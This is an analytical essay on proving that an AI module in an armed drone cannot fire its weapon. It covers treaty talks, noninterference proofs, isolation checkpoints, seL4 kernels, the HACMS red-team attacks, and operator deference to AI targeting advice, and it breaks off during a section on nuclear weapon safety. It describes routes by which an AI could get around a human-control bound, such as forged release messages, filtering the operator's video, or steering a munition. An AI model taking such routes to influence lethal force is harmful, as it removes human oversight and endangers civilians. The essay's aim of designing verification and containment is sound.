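# Proving that an AI system's control of a weapon or device is strictly limited

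## The claim a verifier is asked to accept

Several proposals for AI arms control would let a state put AI into a weapon as long as the AI cannot control certain functions, above all firing. Outsiders would find such a rule hard to check, because only the weapon's owner knows what the engineers built. Proving that an AI system's control of a device is strictly limited means giving outsiders good grounds to believe that the AI cannot perform a particular action, ideally without revealing how the weapon works.

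An armed, remotely piloted drone might have a camera, a flight computer that drives the motors and control surfaces, a radio link to a human operator on the ground, and a weapon-release circuit that drops a bomb when current flows through it. It might also have an AI module, a small computer running a trained model that recognises objects and works out a course. The drone's owner wants other states to believe that the AI on board cannot release the weapon. The drone is an AI-enabled device, meaning a physical device with an AI model embedded in it. Releasing the weapon is the restricted function, the action the AI must not be able to trigger. The bound is the agreed limit that only the operator can cause a release.

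Such machines already exist. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) counted around 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft. Some of these aircraft follow a path, take off and land on their own, while people on the ground control the weapons.

To release a bomb, the drone's operator chooses a target from the camera picture and presses a switch on the console. The console turns the press into a short coded message and adds a digital signature, so that the drone can tell the message from a forgery. The message travels by radio to the drone's receiver, which passes it to the flight computer. The flight computer checks the signature and confirms that the operator has armed the weapon, then sends a signal to the release circuit, which closes and drops the bomb.

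The AI module has no part in that sequence, but it takes pictures from the same camera and sends its steering commands to the same flight computer that handles the release message. A few lines of code in the flight computer could make it treat a command from the AI module as a release message. The owner's claim would then be false, even though the drone would look and fly exactly as before.

### Prover, Verifier and the two meanings of verification

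The device's owner is the Prover, which must show that the device keeps to the bound. The Verifier is the party that must decide whether to believe this, or a neutral agent acting for that party. The terms come from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group centred on Oxford. In a treaty between rivals, each state usually plays both parts, proving its own compliance while checking the other's. Harack and colleagues assume that the Prover wants to demonstrate compliance but will also cheat wherever it expects to escape detection. Even an honest Prover has to satisfy a Verifier who makes that assumption.

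The Verifier needs the Prover's help to check this claim. States can learn a good deal about each other without cooperation, from satellites and spies, but a satellite that can count drones on an airfield cannot show which commands a flight computer will accept.

"Verification" has two meanings here. In arms control, it means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations, according to a United Nations definition cited in Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021). Computer scientists use it to mean checking that software behaves as expected. The strictest version of this is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets a written specification. An engineer might formally verify the flight computer's code and so prove that no input from the AI module ever produces a release signal. That would be a strong result, but the Verifier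 would still have to find out whether the drone on the runway contains that code and whether its wiring matches what the proof assumes. Mittelsteadt uses "verification" alone for the arms-control sense, which is the sensible convention.

Arms controllers have never asked for certainty. Mittelsteadt quotes the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense: a verifier should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. By that standard, one illicitly modified drone may not matter much, but a method of modifying several hundred overnight would.

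### Why the claim is hard to prove

Older arms control mostly dealt with things that inspectors could see or measure. Altmann points out that if states had banned armed uncrewed vehicles altogether, inspectors could have looked for bomb bays, mounting points under the wings and guns. Too many countries now own such aircraft for a complete ban to be realistic. If a rule permits armed drones but forbids autonomous attack, the same airframe can be used in either the permitted or the forbidden way. Altmann says the only difference is in the control software, which either requires a human command for an attack or lets the onboard computer start one.

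The owner would also have a motive to cross the line. A remotely piloted drone loses seconds to the radio link and perhaps minutes to human deliberation. Altmann notes that against an equally capable enemy, such a delay can mean losing the target or the drone. A rival who knows this will not put much trust in a promise. Watching the weapon in use does not settle the matter either. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that public information often fails to establish how far a human took part in a given attack.

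Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and they did it by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this case to argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. This seems right about predicting what a model will do, but it is too pessimistic about the drone, where the owner's claim is partly about wiring. An inspector with access can physically check whether a conductor runs from the AI module to the release circuit.

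The claim is also negative, which is an even bigger obstacle to proving it. The owner could show that the AI *can* release the weapon with one flight over a test range. More generally, according to Harack and colleagues, a state can demonstrate a capability by using it, but may need a great deal of evidence of different kinds to show credibly that it lacks one. A thousand flights in which only the operator released anything would show that the AI did not release the weapon on those flights. They would be weak evidence about the next flight, when some condition in the code might be met for the first time.

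The Verifier has to rule out every route from the AI to the bomb, because a single open route would make the owner's claim false. The AI module might send the flight computer a message that looks like the operator's. It might be able to write to the memory where the flight computer keeps its "armed" flag. A maintenance port could connect two parts that the official diagram shows as separate, or the flight computer could contain a second, undeclared model. On the ground, Harack and colleagues warn, an automated system could send the command in the operator's place. Whether that breaks the bound depends on how the parties worded it.

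Mittelsteadt names three properties of AI that make the search harder. Machine-learned code is often unintelligible even to good engineers, it runs without leaving visible traces, and its owners guard it closely. Many experts concluded that an inspector would need access to all of the drone's software, since any part left unchecked might hide the AI that fires the weapon. Few armed forces would agree to that, because almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an adversary defeat it.

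Still, some negatives are easier to prove than others. A release circuit has a small number of wires going into it, and someone can trace each one back to its source, whereas a Verifier who must show that no secret laboratory exists anywhere in a country has no complete list of places to check. Harack and colleagues note that verification in practice relies on declared objects and on quantities that are known and finite, and a single circuit on a bench fits that description. The claim becomes hard to prove again when it covers every drone in service, including any that the owner never declared, or when a technician can load new software after the inspector leaves.

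### Four verdicts on whether it can be done

The question is older than the current wave of AI. Four answers mark out the range of opinion:

- Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, writing in 2013 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed checking human control after each attack, from securely kept records, and Altmann has since called advance confirmation that a drone cannot attack autonomously "virtually impossible".
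- The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise Congress and the president, went further in 2021 and judged arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", while urging work on technical means to change that.
- Mittelsteadt, in the same year, rejected the idea that inspectors need the whole system, and argued that opening only the subsystems that matter, such as weapon release, could show whether an AI is able to command them.
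- Harack and colleagues, in 2025, considered the drone owner's problem under almost the name used here and found proof technically possible, but thought states unlikely to agree to the inspection it would take.

Altmann and Mittelsteadt disagree less than they appear to, and their remaining disagreement is over whether a drone can be kept unchanged after inspection. Altmann gives two reasons for pessimism about inspecting a drone in advance. The first is that armed forces would reject software inspection as far too intrusive, and Mittelsteadt responds directly to this by proposing a smaller inspection. The second is that even after a clean inspection, the owner could quickly upload a version that attacks autonomously, which a smaller inspection does not prevent. Mittelsteadt offers separate tools for keeping inspected code unchanged, but leaves it to engineers to find out whether they work.

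The Commission's verdict carries less weight against the drone owner than its wording suggests. It covered AI-enabled weapons in general, while the drone owner's claim concerns only one bound on one circuit. The word "currently" in the verdict also refers to 2021. For rules on AI-enabled weapons in general, Harack and colleagues rate verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

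None of this is field evidence. Mittelsteadt presents the mechanisms as possibilities for others to develop. Altmann asks for simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of cheating. Harack and colleagues worked from the literature and from conversations across disciplines.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to elaborate an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to A News, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, so it may not be binding. Some delegations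 would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

The experts will start from a set of "elements" that their predecessors adopted by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. All the public evidence suggests that these elements contain nothing about verification by outsiders, but that evidence is indirect because the adopted document was still unpublished when Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reported on it.

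An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has no verification clause. Under that draft, states would review the legality of their own weapons, test them, train their operators and investigate incidents through internal mechanisms. They would share review practices voluntarily, and only as far as national security and commercial secrecy allowed. The July 2026 draft offered slightly more. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) specifically praised its paragraph requiring such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability might have left records for outsiders to examine. The final version dropped all four requirements and the references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). According to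 the automatic transcript of United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair's summary of the adopted text for diplomats preparing the November conference covered definition, humanitarian law, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but did not mention verification.

At the same meeting, Russia's delegate argued that each state should decide its own forms and methods of human control. Turkey had already said, according to a United Nations transcript, that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Either position would give a Verifier little evidence to examine. Yet the December draft asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Like the drone owner's claim, this is a negative claim about the inside of a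 machine, and only the state making the claim would be in a position to check it.

The experts' December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A drone that keeps to the bound falls outside this definition, so an owner who proves the bound also proves that the rules for autonomous weapons do not apply to the drone. Hours before the adoption in September, the chair recorded the understanding that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. If the example drone needs only a software update to fire on its own, its owner can argue that it is not capable of autonomous attack, and a rival can argue that it is. Neither the chair's statement nor the December draft settles which is right.

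## What it means for an AI's control to be strictly limited

The Geneva definition turns on what a weapon "is capable of", which could refer to the drone's wiring, its processor or its model. "The AI cannot fire the weapon" is just as loose. The owner of the example drone could mean any of five things by it:

- The AI has no access to the release circuit, so nothing the module sends out can close it.
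- The AI has access only under set conditions, for instance after the operator switches on an automatic mode.
- The drone lacks the capacity to attack alone, because its processor is too weak to find and track a target.
- The model will not choose to release the weapon, because its developers trained it to leave that to the operator.
- Nobody has used the drone that way, and a person ordered every release so far.

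Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. One drone's AI module might contain a model trained to attack but have no way to release the bomb. Another drone's AI might be wired directly to the release circuit but have no incidents on record, because the drone has never flown a mission on which that wire mattered.

The claims also need different evidence. Harack and colleagues describe four ways to verify AI-enabled weapons, which fit four of the five claims. To show that the AI has no access, the owner would reveal the hardware design to a neutral agent, who might then check a physical drone. To show a lack of capacity, the owner would demonstrate that the drone has too little computing power, memory, internal bandwidth or electricity for full autonomy. The wiring to the bomb would not matter for this proof. A claim about the model's choices needs proof that the model follows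 the agreed rules and that it is the one in the drone. A claim about past use needs records, which a neutral party could analyse after the mission.

The survey by Harack and colleagues includes no approach specific to conditional access. The closest is a chip that enforces simple rules while the device is running. Harack and colleagues compare this to consumer GPS receivers, which must shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide ballistic missiles. For a weapon, the Verifier would have to check both the lock and whatever opens it.

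Harack and colleagues judge limits on the hardware and limits on the AI's access to be technically possible. They found only speculative methods for proving things about the embedded model. They rate compliant use as the hardest to prove because somebody has to judge the logs without learning military secrets from them, even though keeping the logs needs no speculative technology.

The no-access claim has a practical advantage over a claim about the model. If the AI module cannot affect the release circuit, the Verifier does not need to understand the model, and the owner can replace the model every week without the claim having to be checked again. The Verifier would have to check it again if the flight computer received new software.

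### An exact version of "no access"

"Access" is still vague, since the AI module and the release circuit sit in the same airframe and may share a battery. A more precise question is whether anything the AI does affects the circuit. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a definition for this, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group sees. The "users" can be programs or components. Noninterference is best known for keeping secrets, but it works equally well for keeping out unwanted influence.

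For the drone, let w be any sequence of inputs to the flight computer, with the AI's outputs and the operator's commands in the order they arrive. Let p(w) be the same sequence with the AI's outputs deleted, and let R(w) be what the release circuit does in response to w. The AI does not interfere with the release circuit if

R(w) = R(p(w)) for every possible w.

Suppose the AI sends "turn left", the operator sends "arm", the AI sends "climb" and the operator sends "release". Deleting the AI's outputs leaves "arm" and "release", so the bomb should drop for both the full sequence and the shortened one. Now suppose the operator sends only "arm", and the AI then sends an imitation release command. Deleting the AI's output leaves only "arm", which drops nothing. If the flight computer accepts the imitation, the two sides of the equation differ and the owner's claim is false. Two flights with the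 same human commands reduce to the same shortened sequence, so if the equation holds, the circuit behaves identically on both, whatever the AI sent.

A flight record cannot establish this, because the equation compares what happened with what would have happened had the AI been silent. Nor can anyone test every sequence. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out a way round the problem, based on a theorem of Goguen and Meseguer, that replaces the claim about whole sequences with conditions on single steps. An engineer would mark out the part of the flight computer's memory that bears on release, such as the "armed" flag, and then prove three things:

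- The release circuit's behaviour depends only on that part of the memory.
- No output from the AI changes that part.
- Every other input changes it in a way that depends only on the input and on what that part already holds.

If these conditions hold at every step, the equation holds for sequences of any length. If the AI can write to the "armed" flag, the second condition fails, and the engineer knows which part of the system to check.

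Engineers have completed proofs of this kind for real software, including seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may touch). But Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared a range of such systems in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* and found four different categories of specification, all called noninterference. A Verifier who hears that the flight computer has "proven noninterference" should therefore ask to see the specification. All the systems they analysed were single-threaded, meaning they carry out one stream of instructions. Extending the method to several streams at once is difficult, and a drone has to run its camera, radio and motors at the same time.

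Unlike the drone's bound, the equation also forbids the AI to *prevent* a release, so an AI that blocked the bomb over a hospital would fail the test. The parties could settle for a one-way rule, under which the AI may block a release but never cause one. That would concede more than it seems to, because an AI that can hold back a commanded release can choose when the bomb falls, and therefore what it hits.

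A proof also covers only the system that the engineers wrote down. If a bomb's release circuit closes automatically below a certain altitude, an AI flying the aircraft can drop the bomb by flying low. The equation still holds if the AI has no wire to the circuit and the engineers list the altimeter's readings as inputs independent of the AI. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages of work: finding out what security a community needs, stating it formally, modelling the system and proving that the model satisfies the statement. The altimeter mistake happens before the last stage, which is the only one that is pure mathematics.

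### Hard cases

A drone's AI may locate a target and send the coordinates to a guided bomb, which the operator then releases. The drone meets the limit if the AI is only barred from closing the firing circuit, and Mittelsteadt suggests an interface that would let coordinates through while blocking a command to fire. It doesn't meet a limit that covers aiming, because a different output from the AI would send the bomb somewhere else.

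Rushby studied a position in between, in which one part of a system may affect another only through an intermediary. In one such device, private messages may reach the network only through an encryption unit, except for their address headers, which take a separate bypass. In the drone's case, the AI may affect the operator and the operator may affect the bomb, but the AI may not affect the bomb directly. The test then deletes only the AI outputs that no operator command follows. Changing the coordinates after the operator's last command would therefore break the rule, but changing them just before it would not, so a careful designer would put the coordinates that the operator saw inside the signed release message. Rushby adds that specifying what the intermediary (here, a human operator) must do is a separate problem.

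Even if the release circuit works perfectly, an AI module can influence the operator's decision by choosing which parts of the camera image reach the console. For example, it might outline a truck and leave out the bus beside it before the operator presses the switch. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from the familiar worry that commanders give a machine's recommendation too much weight. In that case, commanders see the alternatives but discount them, whereas here the workflow has narrowed the options before the commander knows there was a choice. The parties could add a second bound, that the AI must not alter the video on its way to the operator, and an inspector could check it in much the same way as the first. This would help, but an AI that steers the aircraft would still affect where the camera points.

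If the radio link fails after a drone has dropped a bomb, the operator has already made the decision to release it. A lost link is a bigger problem with loitering munitions, drones that destroy a target by crashing into it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a weapon may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission. Suppose the operator picks a vehicle, jamming cuts the link, and onboard guidance of a type already in use completes the approach. The weapon attacks by steering into the vehicle, so a rule that lets the AI steer but not fire permits almost everything. The parties could instead agree that the AI may correct the course but not change the target. But once the link is gone, only the model can judge whether the vehicle ahead is still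 the same one, so the owner's claim depends on how the model behaves, which is much harder to prove.

**An automatic mode.** A ship's defensive gun fires by itself at incoming missiles once a sailor has switched it to automatic, so the no-access claim is false. The owner can still claim that the equation holds for every sequence in which nobody has switched the gun to automatic. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for such conditional versions. The Verifier must then confirm that the AI cannot turn the switch itself. A rule that the gun may fire only when a missile is approaching gives much less protection if the same AI detects the missiles, because the AI's own report of a missile then unlocks the gun.

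If a program on the ground signs the release message in the operator's place, the drone cannot distinguish that signature from the operator's. The equation still holds, because it counts the message as a human command.

### Does barring access keep a human in control?

States mostly want the bound because they want people to control the use of force. Written out, the argument from one to the other runs as follows:

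1. The bomb drops only if the release circuit closes.
2. The circuit closes only on the operator's command, and nothing the AI outputs can change that.
3. Only a person can issue the operator's command.
4. That person decides by their own judgement whether to issue it.
5. Therefore a person controls every release.

Inspecting the drone can support the statements about the circuit, but it cannot show who or what is at the console or how a person there makes decisions. Showing that a person sat at the console takes separate evidence.

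Critics can accept every claim about the circuit and the console and still reject the argument's conclusion, because the AI can influence the operator who has the authority to make a release happen. If the operator approves every target the module marks, the AI's output determines what the drone bombs, and the human step only adds a delay. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of misidentified targets and unintended escalation from such systems "even where a human remains formally in control". Simmons-Edler and colleagues would therefore extend oversight to AI that only advises on lethal force.

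Studies conflict on how far people defer to machines. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants sorted simulated targets into enemies and civilians with a robot advising them. They reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though its disagreements were random.

Soldiers may be less likely than the public to follow an AI's wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each cadet answered, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change the answer. A comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries had done the same task. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time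 and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. Being told that an adviser was well tested influenced the cadets more than whether it was a machine. Both groups often kept a wrong answer when the advice was right, though some of those people may have felt sure of their answer.

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, found the opposite tendency. The experimenters built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the experimenters, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI,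 above all when many civilians might be harmed. There was no sign of excessive deference to the machine. More detailed information closed the gap, however. This matters for the objection because what the screen showed changed how willing people were to approve a strike, and in a real system the AI may supply what the screen shows.

Neither military experiment tested conditions close to the worst case for the drone. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which probably made them harder to sway than an operator whose screen already shows a box around the truck. The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act when the system raises no alert, which is the danger when an AI omits things from what it shows the operator. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people wrongly deferred more often to consistently accurate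 automation than to automation whose accuracy varied, so operators might scrutinize a better AI module less.

Evidence from war is thinner. CIGI's *AI at War* describes an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly often approved its suggestions in under 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders chose to accept. If they are right, commanders exercised control in advance by choosing those levels.

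The volume of targets may matter more than any bias. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI finds fifty in a day. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how a US Army corps used an AI-enabled system to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes an American admiral's promise that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. That promise could be kept even if each decision received much less human attention.

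So the objection defeats the conclusion that a person controls every release in any demanding sense, but the bound still has value. If an AI were wired to the release circuit and nothing else stopped it, every mistaken identification would become an attack. The cadets, under favorable conditions, refused the wrong advice more than nine times in ten. People also have real authority when they overrule machines for bad reasons. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* used that authority terribly when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

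The bound also restricts the user even when the operator approves every request or is a computer program. Every release needs a message from outside, so the drone cannot attack where the message cannot reach it. Harack and colleagues argue that this meaningfully limits a weapon's range and autonomy, because continuous contact is hard to guarantee and electronic warfare can cut the radio link. An owner who secretly replaces the operator with a program avoids the delay of human deliberation and the expense of training operators, but the drone still has to wait for the signal and can still be jammed. Some drones use a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of radio, which jamming does not affect, but they can fly only as far as the cable reaches. The bound therefore restrains a cheating owner most on long missions against an enemy with good jammers, and very little at short range over a secure link.

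## Isolating the AI from the restricted function

Mittelsteadt's proposal to open only the subsystems that matter relies on how engineers build weapons. An operating system coordinates subsystems such as sensors, navigation, communications and firing. Each subsystem runs its own programs, and only some of those programs contain AI.

Mittelsteadt calls the open part a verification zone. Inspectors may examine its circuits and code, and find out where its instructions come from. The owner may keep other parts secret in a quarantine zone, but inspectors must assume that this zone contains AI.

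On the example drone, the inspection would go like this:

1. The parties agree which parts carry out a release, and make those parts the verification zone.
2. The owner declares the other subsystems, such as the AI module and the fuel management, to be quarantine zones.
3. Inspectors check that the verification zone itself contains no AI.
4. They trace every input to the zone back to its source.
5. If an instruction can come from a quarantine zone, they must assume that an AI could control the release. If instructions come only from parts that they have also examined and found free of AI, the drone passes.

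The example drone would fail this inspection because its release signal comes from the flight computer, whose software most owners would want to keep secret. The owner could move the release function into a small release controller with its own processor, and open only that to inspection. This would be better than opening the flight computer too, which would reveal a good deal about how the aircraft flies.

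Mittelsteadt expects states to refuse inspection of the operating system and suggests treating it as a black box. This leaves a gap in his proposal, because an operating system controls the memory of every program that runs under it. A secret operating system could alter the release program at any moment, so inspectors would learn nothing useful by reading the program's code. The verification zone needs either its own computer or an operating system that inspectors can also examine.

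### Air gaps and checkpoints

The simplest barrier is an air gap, where two subsystems have no physical means of communicating. If no wire or radio link joins the AI module to the release controller, directly or through other parts, the AI cannot command a release. An inspector can check for such links without reading any code.

A complete air gap is hard to achieve on a drone because the operator's command has to reach the bomb and usually shares a radio and some wiring with everything else. Even where a wiring diagram shows a gap, a technician may carry data across it on a memory stick after every flight. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes an uncrewed helicopter with a USB port for storing flight data, and testers wrote a virus that could enter through that port.

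Where a connection has to exist, Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint, an interface that every instruction entering the verification zone must pass through. It checks who sent each instruction and blocks any from an unauthorised source. The inspector then has one place to look, and the code there can be short enough to understand. Mittelsteadt concedes that forcing all traffic through one point could slow a system down, but a release controller handles so few messages that the delay should hardly matter.

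A checkpoint can also give different sources different degrees of control, as with the interface that accepts an AI's target coordinates but blocks its command to fire. Mittelsteadt calls this a "centaur" checkpoint. It adds risk because the checkpoint has to read data that an AI produced. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study by the US military's research agency, attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers, the routines that convert incoming data into a form a program can use. A badly built parser might let a malformed set of coordinates overwrite the checkpoint's own memory, making the rule against firing worthless. It is safer to put the coordinates in the operator's signed release message.

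Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many current weapons are so interconnected that engineers could not easily divide them into zones, so he expects the change to come gradually, as states build new systems. He notes that the United States was still carrying out its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention more than two decades after joining. He also warns that opening a subsystem helps attackers learn how it works. Finally, he says states need a reason to accept these measures and enough trust in the technical choices, so he wants rivals to do the research together.

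He also assumes that an owner will keep its most secret technology out of any zone it knows inspectors will see. This assumption is plausible for a release controller, which needs no clever technology, but would be much less plausible if the zone had to include targeting.

### What a separation kernel can prove

Some owners would rather run the release program on a processor that also runs other software, to save weight or avoid a redesign. Software then has to keep the programs apart, and ordinary operating systems do this badly. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found, for about $1,300 each, 948 separate flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

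A separation kernel is a small core program that makes the programs on one processor behave as if each had its own computer, with a few fixed connections between them. seL4 is a more general kernel that can do the same job. Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a "capability" for it, a token that the kernel stores and that specifies what the holder may do. Engineers have proved, with a computer checking each step, that:

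- the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else;
- no program ever gains more rights than the access policy allows;
- no program can change data that the policy does not let it change, whatever it does;
- no program can learn another's data without permission, apart from what it might infer from timing.

Integrity, the guarantee about changing data, matters most for the drone. Suppose that the AI runs in one partition and the release program in another, and the policy allows the AI only to send messages to the steering program. The AI then cannot write to the "armed" flag, even if somebody designed it to try. This supplies the hardest step of a noninterference proof, which is showing that no output from the AI changes the memory that affects release. The engineer still has to show that the steering program does not pass the AI's messages on.

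These proofs took a lot of work. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), the kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while a mainstream operating system has tens of millions. The first proof of correctness covered about 8,500 lines and took 11 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, estimated that the proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so nobody is likely to prove a drone's entire software correct. But he also reports early work suggesting that automated tools can verify components of fewer than 500 lines, and a checkpoint could be that small.

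The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, but it has found defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what those classes are. The proofs take for granted that the processor works as specified and that nobody has tampered with it. They do not cover several hundred lines of assembly code, the management of the processor's caches, or about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They also assume that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets hardware read and write memory without going through the processor. The last assumption is awkward for an AI-enabled device, because chips that speed up AI models commonly use direct memory access. Such a chip on the drone's shared computer might overwrite the release program without the kernel being able to stop it.

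Engineers can add hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, and Heiser recommends it. But according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions covers that hardware, the debugging interfaces or the kernel's start-up. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. A Verifier should therefore ask which version of seL4 the drone runs and on which chip, then check the list of proofs for that combination.

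Recent defects show that the assumptions matter in practice. The July release notes from seL4 (2026) describe a cache management fault that let a program with enough rights crash the whole system, even in some verified versions. Another fault could let one program overwrite a single processor register belonging to another program. The seL4 project then audited unproved code and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. A crash would not breach the drone's bound if the release circuit stays open when its controller fails. An overwritten register is more worrying, though nobody has shown that this fault could have triggered a release.

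For the example drone, a separate processor for the release controller is the better choice because it removes the shared memory and, with it, most of these assumptions. seL4 is most useful where the owner cannot add a separate processor. It also solves the problem of the secret operating system, because its code and proofs are public and inspectors could examine the kernel without examining the software that runs on it.

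### The attacks on the Little Bird helicopter

The best test of this approach on a real aircraft comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack a small quadcopter and then Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 the red team broke into the original helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers.

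Both aircraft had a flight computer, which flew the aircraft, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages. On the helicopter, they first moved the existing Linux software, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on seL4. This added no security, but it let them then split the software into separate partitions with narrow connections between them. Next, they rewrote the critical parts, such as communication with the ground, as small programs that did not need Linux. The camera software stayed in its own Linux partition, which the engineers assumed attackers could take over.

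The quadcopter's design resembles Mittelsteadt's checkpoint. One small component checked that each command came from the ground station, and it was the only part of the mission computer that could send messages to the flight computer. The camera software could communicate with the rest of the system only through that component.

The red team had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs (Cofer 2018). DARPA gave the team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, and they failed. DARPA then let them start with full control of the camera partition, and they could not break out of it. In February 2017 they tried again during a flight with people on board, using rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

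This is impressive evidence that a barrier can hold when hostile software is already running on one side of it, which is what an inspector has to assume about a quarantine zone. It also weakens the objection that existing weapons are too interconnected to divide, because Boeing's own engineers did most of the rebuilding on an aircraft whose designers had not planned for it. In a later test, at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, nobody broke into a drone protected by seL4, according to Heiser.

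A trial by Collins Aerospace (2025) is closer to the example drone in one respect, because it isolated the autonomy software itself. The company ran its program for coordinating several drones, without modification, in a virtual machine on seL4, which controlled all the virtual machine's inputs and outputs. The drones completed a surveillance mission, though only in a simulation that included the real hardware.

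The HACMS result is weaker evidence for treaty verification. The red team, whom Cofer calls "friendly adversaries", were outsiders who attacked an aircraft for six weeks without success, and the aircraft's owner wanted it to be secure. In arms control, the owner is the suspect and could build a hidden route from the AI to the bomb and leave it off the drawings. The failed attacks are therefore little evidence that a weapon has no such route when its owner may be hiding one.

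DARPA also overstates what was proved when it describes the hackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. seL4's developers say the argument linking their theorems to the security of the whole system was still informal, and that the proofs did not cover every way partitions could communicate. They also assumed the cryptography was sound and did not consider jamming.

The isolated camera could still cause harm. According to Aviation Today, the helicopter could lock its camera on a point on the ground, calculate the point's position and circle it. A compromised camera partition could therefore send false data to the flight-planning software, so that software had to check the data it received. Similarly, a barrier around the example drone's release circuit would not prevent bad steering or a misleading picture on the operator's console.

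### How nuclear weapons recognise a command

Designers of American nuclear weapons had to solve a similar problem decades earlier. A bomb had to detonate when its crew commanded it to, and not for any other reason, including fire, lightning or a crash. Some older bombs had safety switches that turned when they received 28 volts from the aircraft, so a loose wire carrying the same voltage could turn them too.

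In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. One bomb's parachute opened, as it would have done in an attack. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, draws the lesson that an accident can imitate the conditions of real use. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the safety systems, then developed three principles:

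- Isolation keeps the energy that could set off the weapon away from the parts that it would act on.
- Incompatibility means using a signal or a form of energy that nothing else will produce by accident.
- Inoperability means that a vital part reliably stops working before the isolation fails.

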